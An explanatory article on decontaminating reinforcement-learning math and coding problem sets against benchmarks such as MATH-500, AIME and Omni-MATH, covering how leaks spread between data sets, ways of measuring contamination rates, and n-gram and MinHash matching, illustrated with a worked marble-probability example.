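# Decontaminating reinforcement-learning problem sets against math and coding benchmarks

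## What does it mean to decontaminate a reinforcement-learning problem set?

Decontaminating a problem set means finding and removing training problems that overlap with the benchmarks developers will later use to test a model. A problem set is a collection of questions, each with a reference answer or test cases, that a language model practises on during reinforcement learning. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems for measuring models, not training them. Training data are contaminated when they contain benchmark problems or equivalent ones. A high score may then reflect practice on the test itself.

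Mathematics and programming are especially exposed to contamination because their training sets and benchmarks draw on the same contests, forums and archives. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, found most of one popular benchmark in the uncleaned source data for their own training set. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat reported gains in reasoning as provisional because of contamination, unequal numbers of attempts for the models being compared, and the tendency of trained models to answer where they would earlier have abstained. They still consider the training method effective.

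### Training on problems with checkable answers

That method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of language models. Reinforcement learning for chatbots had commonly used a reward model, a second network that scores answers by human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right.

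An invented problem of the kind that school contests set will serve as an illustration:

> A box holds 6 red and 4 blue marbles. Two marbles are drawn at random without replacement. Find the probability that both are red.

The first marble is red with probability 6/10, and if it is, the second is red with probability 5/9, so the answer is 1/3. In training, the model writes several solutions to this problem, choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt ends with a final answer in a marked place, usually a box in the typesetting language LaTeX. A checker program extracts that answer and compares it with the reference. In the common set-up, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, the checker instead runs the model's code on test cases.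 The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failed attempts less probable.

This kind of checker checks only the final answer. An attempt might argue that there are three possible results (two red, two blue, one of each), so each has probability 1/3. That argument is wrong because the three results are not equally likely, but the answer still matches and the attempt earns the full reward.

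How strongly each attempt counts depends on the algorithm. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares the attempts at one problem with each other and gives every attempt a number, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

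If two of eight attempts at the marble problem reach 1/3, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The published formula does not specify the divisor for the variance, and using seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the size of the reward cancels out. A correct attempt has a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65.

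If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of problems with only correct attempts keeps growing during training. The system discards any problem whose attempts all receive the same reward, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems that the model solves some of the time.

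### How a leaked problem acts in training

Now suppose that the marble problem also belongs to a benchmark. A leak under RLVR has a different effect from a leak at other stages of training, as Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. Pre-training on web text and fine-tuning on worked solutions both raise the probability that the model assigns to the exact text in the data, so a model trained on a benchmark problem and its solution at those stages learns to reproduce the solution.

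Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no solution to copy. Only the checker has the reference answer, so the model must produce that answer itself before there is anything to reinforce. Once an attempt succeeds, the reward makes similar attempts more likely, so the next group of attempts tends to contain more successes. This can continue until every attempt succeeds and the rewards no longer provide a training signal. By then, if the problem came from a benchmark, the model reliably gives the benchmark's answer.

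Training can repeat the same problems many times. In trial runs on 7,473 school problems, *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm than GRPO and trained for about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 13 passes over the set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, trained for 500 steps on batches of 128 problems, with eight attempts at each problem. On a set of 17,000 problems, that schedule would use each problem three or four times, for a total of about thirty attempts per problem.

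Some of what the model learns this way is legitimate. Attempts that multiply 6/10 by 5/9 teach a method that works on any box of marbles. But the mistaken argument about three equally likely results earns the same reward. A model that learned it would answer this benchmark problem correctly and fail on most similar problems, so the benchmark score can't show which method a model has learned.

There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning on a problem changes how a model later responds to it. Tao and colleagues mixed half of the problems from two benchmarks into a larger training corpus, then compared how the trained models behaved on the included and excluded halves. On the included problems, the models' word choice tended to become closer to deterministic, and when asked for a different solution, the models tended to give one close to the original. Reinforcement learning also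 narrows a model's output on unseen problems, so the difference is one of degree.

A leaked problem also doesn't always inflate a score. If the base model (the model before the reinforcement learning under study) never gets the problem right, the problem provides no training signal, and if it always does, its score on that problem can't improve. Leaks matter most for problems the base model gets right only some of the time.

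### The benchmarks at issue

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Each has a worked solution with a boxed final answer, and fixed formatting rules (probabilities, for example, appear as simplified fractions) let a program grade answers by exact match. Many of the problems are available on a public forum for contest mathematics.

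A problem set is clean or contaminated only with respect to particular benchmarks, so a claim of decontamination has to list them. The MATH test set is an example. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) needed more training material, so it moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into its training set and kept 500, drawn uniformly at random, for evaluation. Those 500 are now called MATH-500. Anyone who reports only a MATH-500 score can legitimately train on the other 4,500 problems, but doing so contaminates a score on the full MATH test set.

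The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest run by the Mathematical Association of America. Each year has two exams, AIME I and AIME II, with 15 problems each. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes grading simple and lucky guesses rare. Because there are only 30 problems a year, a single leaked problem can change a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a paper on training systems of several cooperating models, notes that public releases include the problem statements, answers and detailed solutions. Researchers treat each year's edition as a separate benchmark. The 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that the risk of contamination is lower for models whose training data end before those dates.

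In contest-programming benchmarks, the model reads a task statement and writes a program instead of giving a number. The program has to produce the right output on a series of tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects such tasks from the competition sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and keeps adding new ones. Its abstract describes a collection of over five hundred problems published between May 2023 and May 2024.

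### Decontamination and deduplication

Developers of problem sets usually also deduplicate them, which is easy to confuse with decontamination because both can use the same tools. Deduplication compares training problems with each other and keeps one copy of each, while decontamination compares them with benchmark problems and removes any that overlap. A deduplicated set can therefore still contain every AIME 2025 problem, and a decontaminated set can still contain fifty copies of an exercise found in no benchmark.

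He and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. To show that their set was new, they compared it with other public training sets, counting two problems as the same when an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.98. About 82,800 of their problems matched none in the other sets. This figure does not measure benchmark overlap, which they checked separately by comparing their set with the test problems of more than a dozen benchmarks.

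Removing duplicates reduces how often a leaked problem appears in each pass through the data, but it still leaves one copy. In RLVR, the model attempts every problem several times, often over several passes, so it can be rewarded many times on that one copy.

### Four grades of overlap

A training problem can resemble a benchmark problem more or less closely. If the marble problem is the benchmark item, a training set might contain it in any of these forms:

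| Grade of overlap | Text in the training set | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A box holds 6 red and 4 blue marbles. Two marbles are drawn at random without replacement. Find the probability that both are red. | 1/3 |
| Copy with different formatting | `A box holds $6$ red and $4$ blue marbles.\n\nTwo marbles are drawn at random without replacement.\n\nFind the probability that both are red.` | 1/3 |
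| Rewording | An urn contains ten balls, six red and four blue. Someone takes out two of them together without looking. How likely is it that neither is blue? | 1/3 |
| Altered variant | A box holds 8 red and 4 blue marbles. Two marbles are drawn at random without replacement. Find the probability that both are red. | 14/33 |

The copy with different formatting adds LaTeX dollar signs around the numbers and line breaks (shown as `\n`) between the sentences. The two versions would look the same to a reader once typeset, but a program that compares raw characters would not match them. Such copies are common. Huang and colleagues show a MATH-500 problem, about a game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta, that also appears in the public training set DeepScaleR with the same content and answer (−3/8) but a different layout.

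The rewording is a semantic duplicate, meaning the same problem stated in different words, notation or language. A Chinese translation of the marble problem would also be one. In RLVR, a semantic duplicate has nearly the same effect as an exact copy, because training rewards the same calculation and final answer.

Altered variants are harder to classify. They change the numbers, the conditions or the quantity asked for, so the answer may differ. Some still require almost all the same reasoning as the original. For example, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer became an integer, which is easier to check. Rewritten this way, the marble problem might ask for m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms. The reference answer would then be 4, but the reasoning would be the same up to the final addition.

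Even when a problem has been altered, the benchmark's answer can sometimes be worked out from the training answer. Huang and colleagues found two versions of a puzzle about moving powers of two between nine cells, one in the training set Big-Math and one in the benchmark IMO-AnswerBench. One version asks for the largest number of moves as a formula in n. The other adds an irrelevant genie and fixes n at 40. Its answer, 200,293,447, is the value the formula gives for n = 40.

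The marble variant in the table is a milder case. Rewarding a model for answering 14/33 reinforces the right method and discourages the argument from three equally likely results, which would again give 1/3. One can fairly call that ordinary learning, and removing every problem about drawing two marbles from a box would remove the topic along with the leak. The case for removing the variant is that a benchmark should measure more than the ability to repeat a practised calculation with one number changed. He and colleagues aimed to remove identical questions and paraphrases, a rule that, taken literally, would keep the variant with 8 red marbles.

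A rule like that is difficult to automate. The altered variant differs from the original in only one word out of 24 but has a different answer, while the urn problem has the same answer but shares very few words with the original. Matching runs of words will therefore tend to flag the variant and miss the urn problem. Comparing meanings requires distinguishing the variant from the original, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

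## How much benchmark overlap do public problem sets contain, and how did it get there?

Public problem sets overlap with benchmarks largely because developers build new sets out of old ones. Once a contest problem enters a popular collection, it reappears in sets built from that collection, often without its source label. Huang and colleagues reconstructed this history for mathematics by comparing the problems themselves. They gathered thirteen public problem sets for RLVR, ranging from DAPO, with 17,000 problems, to Eurus-2, with 481,000, along with five older collections that supplied many of them.

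### Tracing each problem to its earliest copy

Their procedure, ATLAS, starts by putting every problem into a standard format and computing a hash of its text, a short code that is the same for identical texts and, for practical purposes, different for any others. ATLAS then works through the collections in order of publication. It creates a record for each new hash and adds any later copy to that record, with the copy's date, answer and source label. It takes the problem's origin from the earliest copy. For example, if a 2024 collection labeled the marble problem with a forum's name and a 2025 set contained the same text without a label, ATLAS would put both copies in one record and trace the 2025 copy back to the forum.

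Hashing matches only identical text, and small differences can remain after problems are converted to the standard format. For problems whose origin was still unknown, the researchers inspected the records by hand and then compared embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, measures how close they are, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. When an untraced problem was similar enough to a known one, ATLAS merged the two records. If too many problems remained untraced, the researchers looked for a collection they had missed, added it to the pool and ran the procedure again.

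Huang and colleagues traced all but 4,074 of the 1,450,827 problems in the final tally, nearly all of them to 20 original sources. The two largest sources, Chinese school exercises and olympiad problems, supply 44% of the total. Another 31% comes from five sources that the researchers class as synthetic or weakly synthetic, meaning that a program or a language model produced many of the problems. Individual RLVR sets add few original problems. DAPO's set, for example, has about 17,000 problems, but only 5,294 problems in the whole collection originated in DAPO.

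The origin here means the earliest copy in the pool, though an older one may exist in a textbook or forum thread that nobody collected. Huang and colleagues relied heavily on manual work and could trace several branches back only to data sets from around 2014.

The researchers also compared the problems with 14 mathematics benchmarks, from the grade-school exercises of GSM8K to the olympiad problems of IMO-AnswerBench. They counted a similarity of 90% or more as a leak and found 36,148 leaked instances. That number is equal to about 2.5% of the 1.45 million problems, but it doesn't measure how much of any one benchmark has leaked.

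### How benchmark problems get in

Much of the reuse passes through NuminaMath, a collection of contest problems, school exercises, forum posts and synthetic problems. Its two editions hold 859,000 and 896,000 problems. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) mapped such reuse from documentation rather than from the problems themselves. Language models read the web pages, code repositories and papers that describe 83 widely used training sets, and extracted every statement about where the data came from. They then did the same for each source they found, and for its sources. The map has 430 data sets and 971 links. Thirteen data sets draw directly on the first edition of NuminaMath, 14 on GSM8K and 19 on MATH. NuminaMath itself draws on both GSM8K and MATH.

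A problem can enter the same set by several paths. Light-R1-SFTData, a set of problems with worked solutions, takes NuminaMath material from two intermediate sets, OpenR1-Math-220k and OpenThoughts-114k. Developers who know a problem only from an earlier training set have little reason to suspect that it came from a benchmark. For example, Caco-1.3M, a set of 1.3 million problems with worked solutions, draws on two RLVR sets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, that include problems from the olympiad benchmark Omni-MATH. As a result, Li and colleagues found 1,672 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 problems in Caco-1.3M, even though its developers did not add the benchmark directly.

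A path on this map shows how benchmark problems could have reached a data set, but only comparing the problems can establish that they did. DeepMath-103K, which He and colleagues built, is downstream of TheoremQA, a benchmark of questions about theorems, with three other data sets in between. Yet it is not among the sets where Li and colleagues found exact copies of TheoremQA questions. It may still contain reworded copies, since He and colleagues used a language model to rewrite questions that people had phrased conversationally. The map also has gaps wherever developers did not document their sources.

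Omni-MATH entered DeepScaleR and Big-Math because its creators published it without a training split. MATH is divided into training and test problems, so a developer can tell which ones to leave out. Omni-MATH is a single collection of hard problems with answers, which is also what developers of RLVR sets look for. Huang and colleagues put 6,093 problems under a separate label for four collections of this kind: Omni-MATH, HARP, MathOdyssey and AMC 2023. HARP consists of contest problems with human annotations, and AMC 2023 comes from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose best performers go on to the AIME.

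Omni-MATH also contains problems that appear in other benchmarks. The Archimedes and Brahmagupta problem from MATH-500 entered DeepScaleR through Omni-MATH, and the puzzle about powers of two entered Big-Math the same way. A developer who trains on Omni-MATH and reports only MATH-500 can therefore contaminate that score without noticing.

Many developers also remove the options from multiple-choice questions and ask for the answer itself, because in RLVR a random guess among five options earns the reward one time in five. The ATLAS breakdown labels 32,227 problems as reformulated by Big-Math's developers. If a contest had offered 1/5, 4/15, 1/3, 2/5 and 3/5 as answers to the marble problem, removing them would change the problem's hash but not the calculation or the answer.

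Contest problems enter problem sets through forums even when a developer avoids every contest archive. Students post them there to ask for help or compare solutions, and don't always name the contest. ATLAS traced 107,244 problems to Art of Problem Solving, a forum for contest mathematics, and 97,025 to the question-and-answer site Math StackExchange.

The experience of He and colleagues shows how little protection a careful choice of sources gives. They built their raw pool of 2,869,000 questions only from the training splits of open data sets. The pool combined NuminaMath with discussions from Math StackExchange, which they chose because it had a larger share of difficult problems. When they compared the pool with common benchmarks, they found these shares of the benchmark problems in it:

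| Benchmark | Share found in the raw pool |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90% |
| AMC 2023 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 76.6% |
| Minerva Math | 35.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% |

Minerva Math contains university-level science and math questions, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems in English and Chinese. The training splits didn't prevent the overlap because a split separates a collection's training problems only from test problems in the same collection. The creators of a forum collection can divide their posts into two parts without checking either against the AIME. These percentages describe the pool before He and colleagues removed the problems that their filter had matched to benchmarks.

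Overlap can even arise after a problem set is released, if a new benchmark includes an old problem. DeepMath-103K appeared in April 2025 and the benchmark BeyondAIME in June. Huang and colleagues found that both contain a problem about 1,997 real numbers, each between −1/√3 and √3, that add up to −318√3. One version asks for the largest possible sum of their twelfth powers, and the other asks for the largest integer that does not exceed this maximum. The maximum is an integer, 189,548, so both versions have the same answer. The ATLAS trace leads back to Math StackExchange. Checking DeepMath-103K against BeyondAIME before release could not have caught the problem, because BeyondAIME did not exist yet.

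### Two ways of stating a contamination rate

The percentages from He and colleagues' pool are shares of a benchmark. A developer can also state contamination as a share of the training set. The two rates count different things:

share of the benchmark = benchmark problems with at least one match in the training set / all benchmark problems

share of the training set = training problems with at least one match in the benchmark / all training problems

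The share of a benchmark that appears in a training set can be much larger than the share of the training set that matches the benchmark, because benchmarks are small and training sets are large. The 90% for AIME 2024 is 27 of its 30 problems. If each had one copy in the raw pool, the copies would make up about one question in 106,000. MATH-500 adds 383 leaked problems, for a total of 410. Even if the pool contained ten copies of each, only 0.14% of it would match either benchmark.

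Omni-MATH allows a comparison across public sets. Li and colleagues counted how many of its 4,406 problems each training set contains, and Huang and colleagues list the sizes of the RLVR sets. Dividing one by the other gives a rough share of the training set, on the assumption that each leaked problem occurs once:

| Training set | Approximate size | Omni-MATH problems found | Share of Omni-MATH | Share of the training set |
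|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1 | 105,000 | 4,265 | 96.8% | 4.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 40,300 | 3,502 | 79.5% | 8.7% |
| Big-Math | 216,000 | 2,554 | 58.0% | 1.2% |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,300,000 | 1,672 | 37.9% | 0.13% |

The size listed for Big-Math is that of a processed release, so its figure in the last column is especially approximate. Skywork-OR1 contains more of Omni-MATH than DeepScaleR does, but leaked problems make up a smaller share of Skywork-OR1 because it is more than twice as large. Caco-1.3M contains over a third of the benchmark, although it looks almost clean if you read only the last column. Coding sets can also contain much of a benchmark. Li and colleagues found 89 of 101 LiveCodeBench problems in DeepCoder, an RLVR set.

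Repeated copies also make the two rates differ, because they raise the training share but not the benchmark share. Suppose a training set has 100,000 problems and a benchmark has 30. If 27 benchmark problems each appear once in the training set, the training share is 0.027% and the benchmark share is 90%. If only one benchmark problem appears, but fifty times, the training share is 0.05% and the benchmark share is 3.3%. Deduplication would cut those fifty copies to one and leave the benchmark share unchanged. Adding a million clean problems would also lower the training share without removing any leaked problems.

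The benchmark share is more useful than the training share for judging a benchmark score, because it gives the part of the score that practice on leaked problems could affect, though not the size of the effect. When Huang and colleagues retrained models on cleaned versions of two sets, the average scores did not fall. The training share is more useful for estimating how much material a developer would lose by removing the overlap.

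The number of leaked problems a model practises on depends on how much of the set is used in training, as well as on the overlap rate. Huang and colleagues' training schedule draws 64,000 problems in total. That is about 1.6 passes through DeepScaleR, enough to reach all 3,502 leaked Omni-MATH problems at least once. The same schedule covers only about 30% of Big-Math, so a model would practise on roughly 760 of the 2,554 leaked problems.

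### What counts as a match

Both rates also depend on what counts as a match. Li and colleagues required identical text, so their figures are best read as minimums. The 79.5% for DeepScaleR is unlikely to include many false matches, but it could rise under a method that tolerates formatting changes.

The detector that He and colleagues used was much broader. It searched for problems with similar embeddings and then asked a language model whether they were the same. One of their examples of contamination is a Math StackExchange question about the number of routes between opposite corners of a 20 × 20 grid. The detector matched it to an AIME 2024 problem about an 8 × 8 grid, where only paths that change direction exactly four times count.

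The two problems share a setting, but someone can solve the forum question without knowing how to solve the AIME problem. Every route in the forum question has 40 steps, 20 of them to the right, so the standard answer is the number of ways to choose 20 steps out of 40. In the AIME problem, a path with four turns has five straight stretches. If the path starts horizontally, three stretches are horizontal and two are vertical. The eight horizontal steps can be divided into three nonempty stretches in 21 ways, and the eight vertical steps into two in 7 ways, which gives 147 paths. Another 147 start vertically, for a total of 294. Practice on the forum question would teach at most a small part of this argument.

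Their example for AMC 2023 is a closer match. The forum question is to find the largest amount that coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise cannot pay exactly, and the answer is 7. The contest problem uses coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents and requires the sum of the digits of that amount. The amount is 29 cents, so the answer is 11. This is an altered variant under the grades of overlap described earlier.

Such examples make the 90% for AIME 2024 hard to interpret as a rate of copying. Each AIME problem that has no better match than the grid question adds 3.3 percentage points to that figure. It is still a useful warning that the pool contained material close to most of the exam, and a cautious developer may prefer to remove too much.

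Huang and colleagues use a different cut-off, 90% similarity. The powers-of-two puzzle and its version with a genie have a similarity of 0.9002, so they only just count as a leak. The researchers note that a few more leaks may lie around 80%. Their count of 36,148 would therefore change if they moved the cut-off.

He and colleagues also ran a character-based check of several public RLVR sets against MATH-500 alone. For each pair of problems, they counted the single-character insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other, divided that count by the texts' combined length, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. They treated scores above 90% as contamination. Most sets had some overlap, but DeepMath-103K had none. This check would flag the marble variant with 8 red marbles, which scores about 99%.

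## How does n-gram matching find copied problems?

A copied problem usually keeps long stretches of the original wording, even when someone has changed the layout or replaced a few words. N-gram matching searches for these stretches. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "drawn at random without replacement" is a 5-gram. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that the method dominates in practice because it is simple and works on very large data sets. A developer can also check any match by reading the words the two texts share.

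### Normalising the text

The program first normalises both texts so that trivial differences don't break a match. It typically converts everything to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces, reduces line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces, and removes or standardises LaTeX commands. The marble problem becomes a list of 24 words:

> a box holds 6 red and 4 blue marbles two marbles are drawn at random without replacement find the probability that both are red

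The copy with dollar signs and extra line breaks turns into the same 24 words. Without this step, `$6$` and `6` would count as different words.

Huang and colleagues list several leaked problems that differ from the benchmark version mainly in formatting, and argue that conventional rule-based filters have trouble with them. Filters that compare whole texts exactly do have this trouble, but searching for shared n-grams works better. For example, the last two sentences in both versions of the problem about a game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta contain the same 24 words, which gives twelve matching 13-grams.

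Another of their pairs is a problem about polynomials that appears in both DAPO's training set and OlympiadBench. One version has "non-negative", `\geq` and `x^i` where the other has "nonnegative", `\geqslant` and `x^{i}`. Deleting the hyphen makes the two spellings match, but replacing it with a space leaves two words in one version and one in the other. The problem is still easy to find because the opening sentences share 15 consecutive words, starting with "denote the set of all polynomials".

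It is less certain whether n-gram matching would catch the problem about 1,997 real numbers, which appears in both DeepMath-103K and BeyondAIME. Both versions begin by stating that real numbers x₁, x₂, …, x₁₉₉₇ "satisfy the following", but the next word is "conditions" in one and "two" in the other. If each variable and the dots count as one word, the shared run is nine words, long enough for an 8-gram match but too short for a 13-gram match. The later formulas might contain a longer shared run, depending on how the program treats differences in notation, such as `\leq` in one version and `\le` in the other.

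### Building an index

Comparing every training problem with every benchmark problem would take a long time. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, audited 16 public RLVR math sets with a total of 1,673,514 training problems against 1,949 benchmark problems. That makes about 3.3 billion pairs. An index lets a program skip nearly all of them:

1. The program cuts each benchmark problem into overlapping n-grams. A problem with w words has w − n + 1 of them, so the marble problem has 17 8-grams and 12 13-grams.
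2. It hashes each n-gram and stores the hash in a table, together with a list of the benchmark problems that contain that n-gram. Programmers call this an inverted index, because it leads from phrases to texts instead of from texts to phrases.
3. It reads the training problems one at a time, cuts and hashes them in the same way, and looks up each hash in the table.
4. For every benchmark problem that turns up, it counts the shared n-grams and applies a rule to decide whether the overlap is large enough.

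With 8-grams, a 50-word training problem needs 43 lookups, no matter how many benchmark problems the index holds. Most training problems match nothing and need no further work.

### Deciding how much overlap is enough

The simplest rule flags a training problem if it shares even one n-gram with any benchmark problem. *MathForm* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into the formal language Lean, removes every training example that shares at least one 13-gram with its benchmarks. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a command-line terminal, uses the same test to measure overlap and notes that a larger n produces fewer spurious matches.

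Other rules set a minimum proportion. Let G(B) be the set of n-grams in a benchmark problem and G(T) the set in a training problem. Containment is the share of the benchmark problem's n-grams that also occur in the training problem:

containment = |G(B) ∩ G(T)| / |G(B)|

Jaccard similarity divides the same count by the number of different n-grams in the two texts together:

Jaccard = |G(B) ∩ G(T)| / |G(B) ∪ G(T)|

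Containment and Jaccard similarity give different results when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose a training set contains the marble problem word for word, followed by 26 words of instructions on how to format the answer. The training text then has 50 words and 43 8-grams, including all 17 from the benchmark problem. Containment is 17/17, or 100%, but Jaccard similarity is only 17/43, or about 40%. A developer who uses Jaccard similarity has to strip such instructions first. This can take some manual work, since Huang and colleagues found that a single data set may append several differently worded instructions to its problems. They inspected 30 to 50 examples from each set before extracting the questions.

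Containment can also be measured from the training document's side. *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on n-gram language models, discards a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the evaluation data. This rule removes documents that consist mostly of test material. It would keep the marble problem with its added instructions, because only 12 of that text's 38 n-grams come from the benchmark. Measuring from the benchmark side makes more sense for RLVR, where a model can earn rewards many times on a single short problem.

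Some developers save time by checking only a sample of n-grams. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an openly released model, does this for its supervised fine-tuning data, which is used in the stage before reinforcement learning. It takes about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops any training example that contains at least half of them. For the contest benchmarks AIME and HMMT and the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the developers also checked every 8-word phrase, because they considered these most prone to leakage.

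### Estimating Jaccard similarity with MinHash

Computing Jaccard similarity exactly requires the full set of n-grams from each text. MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers, called a signature, and estimates the similarity from the signatures.

To get one number of the signature, the program applies a hash function to every n-gram in a text and keeps the smallest result. It does the same with the other text, using the same function. Now consider all the n-grams that occur in either text. A good hash function gives each of them an equal chance of having the smallest value. If that n-gram belongs to both texts, both minimums are the same. If it belongs to only one text, they differ, apart from rare cases in which two n-grams happen to get the same hash. So:

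probability that the minimums agree = |G(B) ∩ G(T)| / |G(B) ∪ G(T)| = Jaccard

One hash function gives only a yes or no, so the program repeats the procedure with many functions and uses the share of agreements as its estimate. Xin's audit uses 128 functions, which gives the estimate a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/128), where J is the true similarity. For J = 0.6 this is about 0.043, so most estimates fall between 0.51 and 0.69. The estimate for a pair close to a cut-off can therefore fall on either side of it by chance.

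Comparing all the signatures with each other would still mean billions of comparisons. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) reduces the number by dividing each signature into b bands of r numbers. It compares two problems only if they agree on every number in at least one band, which happens with this probability:

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 32 bands of four numbers, a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 has a 99% chance of reaching the comparison, and a pair with a similarity of 0.2 has a 5% chance.

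*AgentMath* (2025), which describes a model that solves math problems using tools, uses MinHash and LSH on sets of 4-grams. The developers screened 346,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 42,000 for reinforcement learning against AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, they used the program Jieba to divide Chinese text into words. The n-gram matching was the second of three stages, which together removed about 8,300 samples.

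### The effect of one changed word

A changed word breaks every n-gram that includes it, so the number of broken n-grams depends on n and on the word's position in the problem. For example, one edit to the marble problem replaces "drawn" with "taken" and leaves the answer at 1/3. Another changes 6 red marbles to 8, which changes the answer to 14/33.

| n | n-grams in the original | Shared after "drawn" → "taken" | Shared after 6 → 8 |
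|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 17 (containment 81%, Jaccard 0.68) | 17 (containment 81%, Jaccard 0.68) |
| 8 | 17 | 9 (containment 53%, Jaccard 0.36) | 13 (containment 76%, Jaccard 0.62) |
| 13 | 12 | 0 | 8 (containment 67%, Jaccard 0.50) |

Every 13-gram in the problem includes "drawn", the thirteenth word, but only the first four include the number 6, the fourth word. A rule that looks for one shared 13-gram would therefore miss the copy with the same answer and flag the variant with a different answer.

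No threshold catches the copy with "taken" without also flagging the variant with 8 red marbles, because the variant scores at least as high in every row. With 8-grams, a containment threshold of 50% catches both, 60% flags only the variant, and 80% leaves both in the training set. The scores fall in this order only because of where the two changed words appear. If the copy had instead replaced "holds", the third word, with "contains", nine of the twelve 13-grams would still have matched.

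Shorter n-grams tolerate more rewording, but they also occur in more unrelated problems. Thousands of exercises could share the 4-gram "Find the probability that", so a rule based on one shared 4-gram would be useless. Developers who choose a small n need to require that a large proportion of the n-grams match, as with a Jaccard cut-off. Based on the 4-gram row in the table, a cut-off of 0.6 would remove both edited problems. The rewording about an urn would still pass, because the longest run of words it shares with the marble problem is "red and".

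A few small edits can also remove most of the matches. With 8-grams, replacing "drawn" with "taken" and "find" with "calculate" leaves 5 of 17 matches, or 29%, even though the rest of the problem is unchanged.

One way to reduce this effect is to count words instead of n-grams. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, describes a version of the Tulu 3 decontamination toolkit that finds matching 5-grams and then computes the share of the benchmark item's tokens that they cover. After the change to "taken", matching 5-grams still cover 23 of the 24 words, or 96%. Containment would be 75%, because the changed word breaks five of the twenty 5-grams. The variant with 8 red marbles has 83% coverage, since the three words before the number are too few to form a 5-gram. The reworded copy now scores higher, but again only because of where the changes fall. Changing the last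 word of the problem from "red" to "blue" would also give 96% coverage, although the answer would then be 2/15.

### Short problems and stock phrases

Other short problems are as fragile as the marble problem. Changing one word breaks at most n n-grams, but a problem of up to 2n − 1 words has no more than n. With 13-grams, a single edit near the middle can therefore hide any problem of 25 words or fewer. With 8-grams, the limit is 15 words.

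Problems with fewer than n words have no n-grams to match. "What is the greatest prime factor of 99?" has eight words, so a filter that relies on 13-grams can't find even an exact copy. Xin's audit also compares the whole normalised text, which finds exact copies of these short problems.

Long n-grams can also match by accident when problems use standard phrases. Many AIME problems ask for a fraction in a form that gives an integer answer. The marble problem would then read:

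> A box holds 6 red and 4 blue marbles. Two marbles are drawn at random without replacement. The probability that both are red can be expressed as m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n.

An unrelated problem about tossing three coins could end with the same formula. The two problems would then share their last 18 words after normalisation, starting at "can be expressed", which gives six shared 13-grams. A rule requiring only one shared 13-gram would flag the coin problem. A containment threshold of 50% would not, because those six are only 21% of the marble problem's twenty-nine 13-grams.

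The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, handles such phrases with a list of exceptions. The developers collected 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training data, and tried not to remove text for containing them. One is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", a normalised list of options that appears in many multiple-choice tests. Any other shared 13-gram counts as contamination. If a text has none, the algorithm counts shared 7-grams and compares the result with two thresholds, one for contamination and one for partial contamination.

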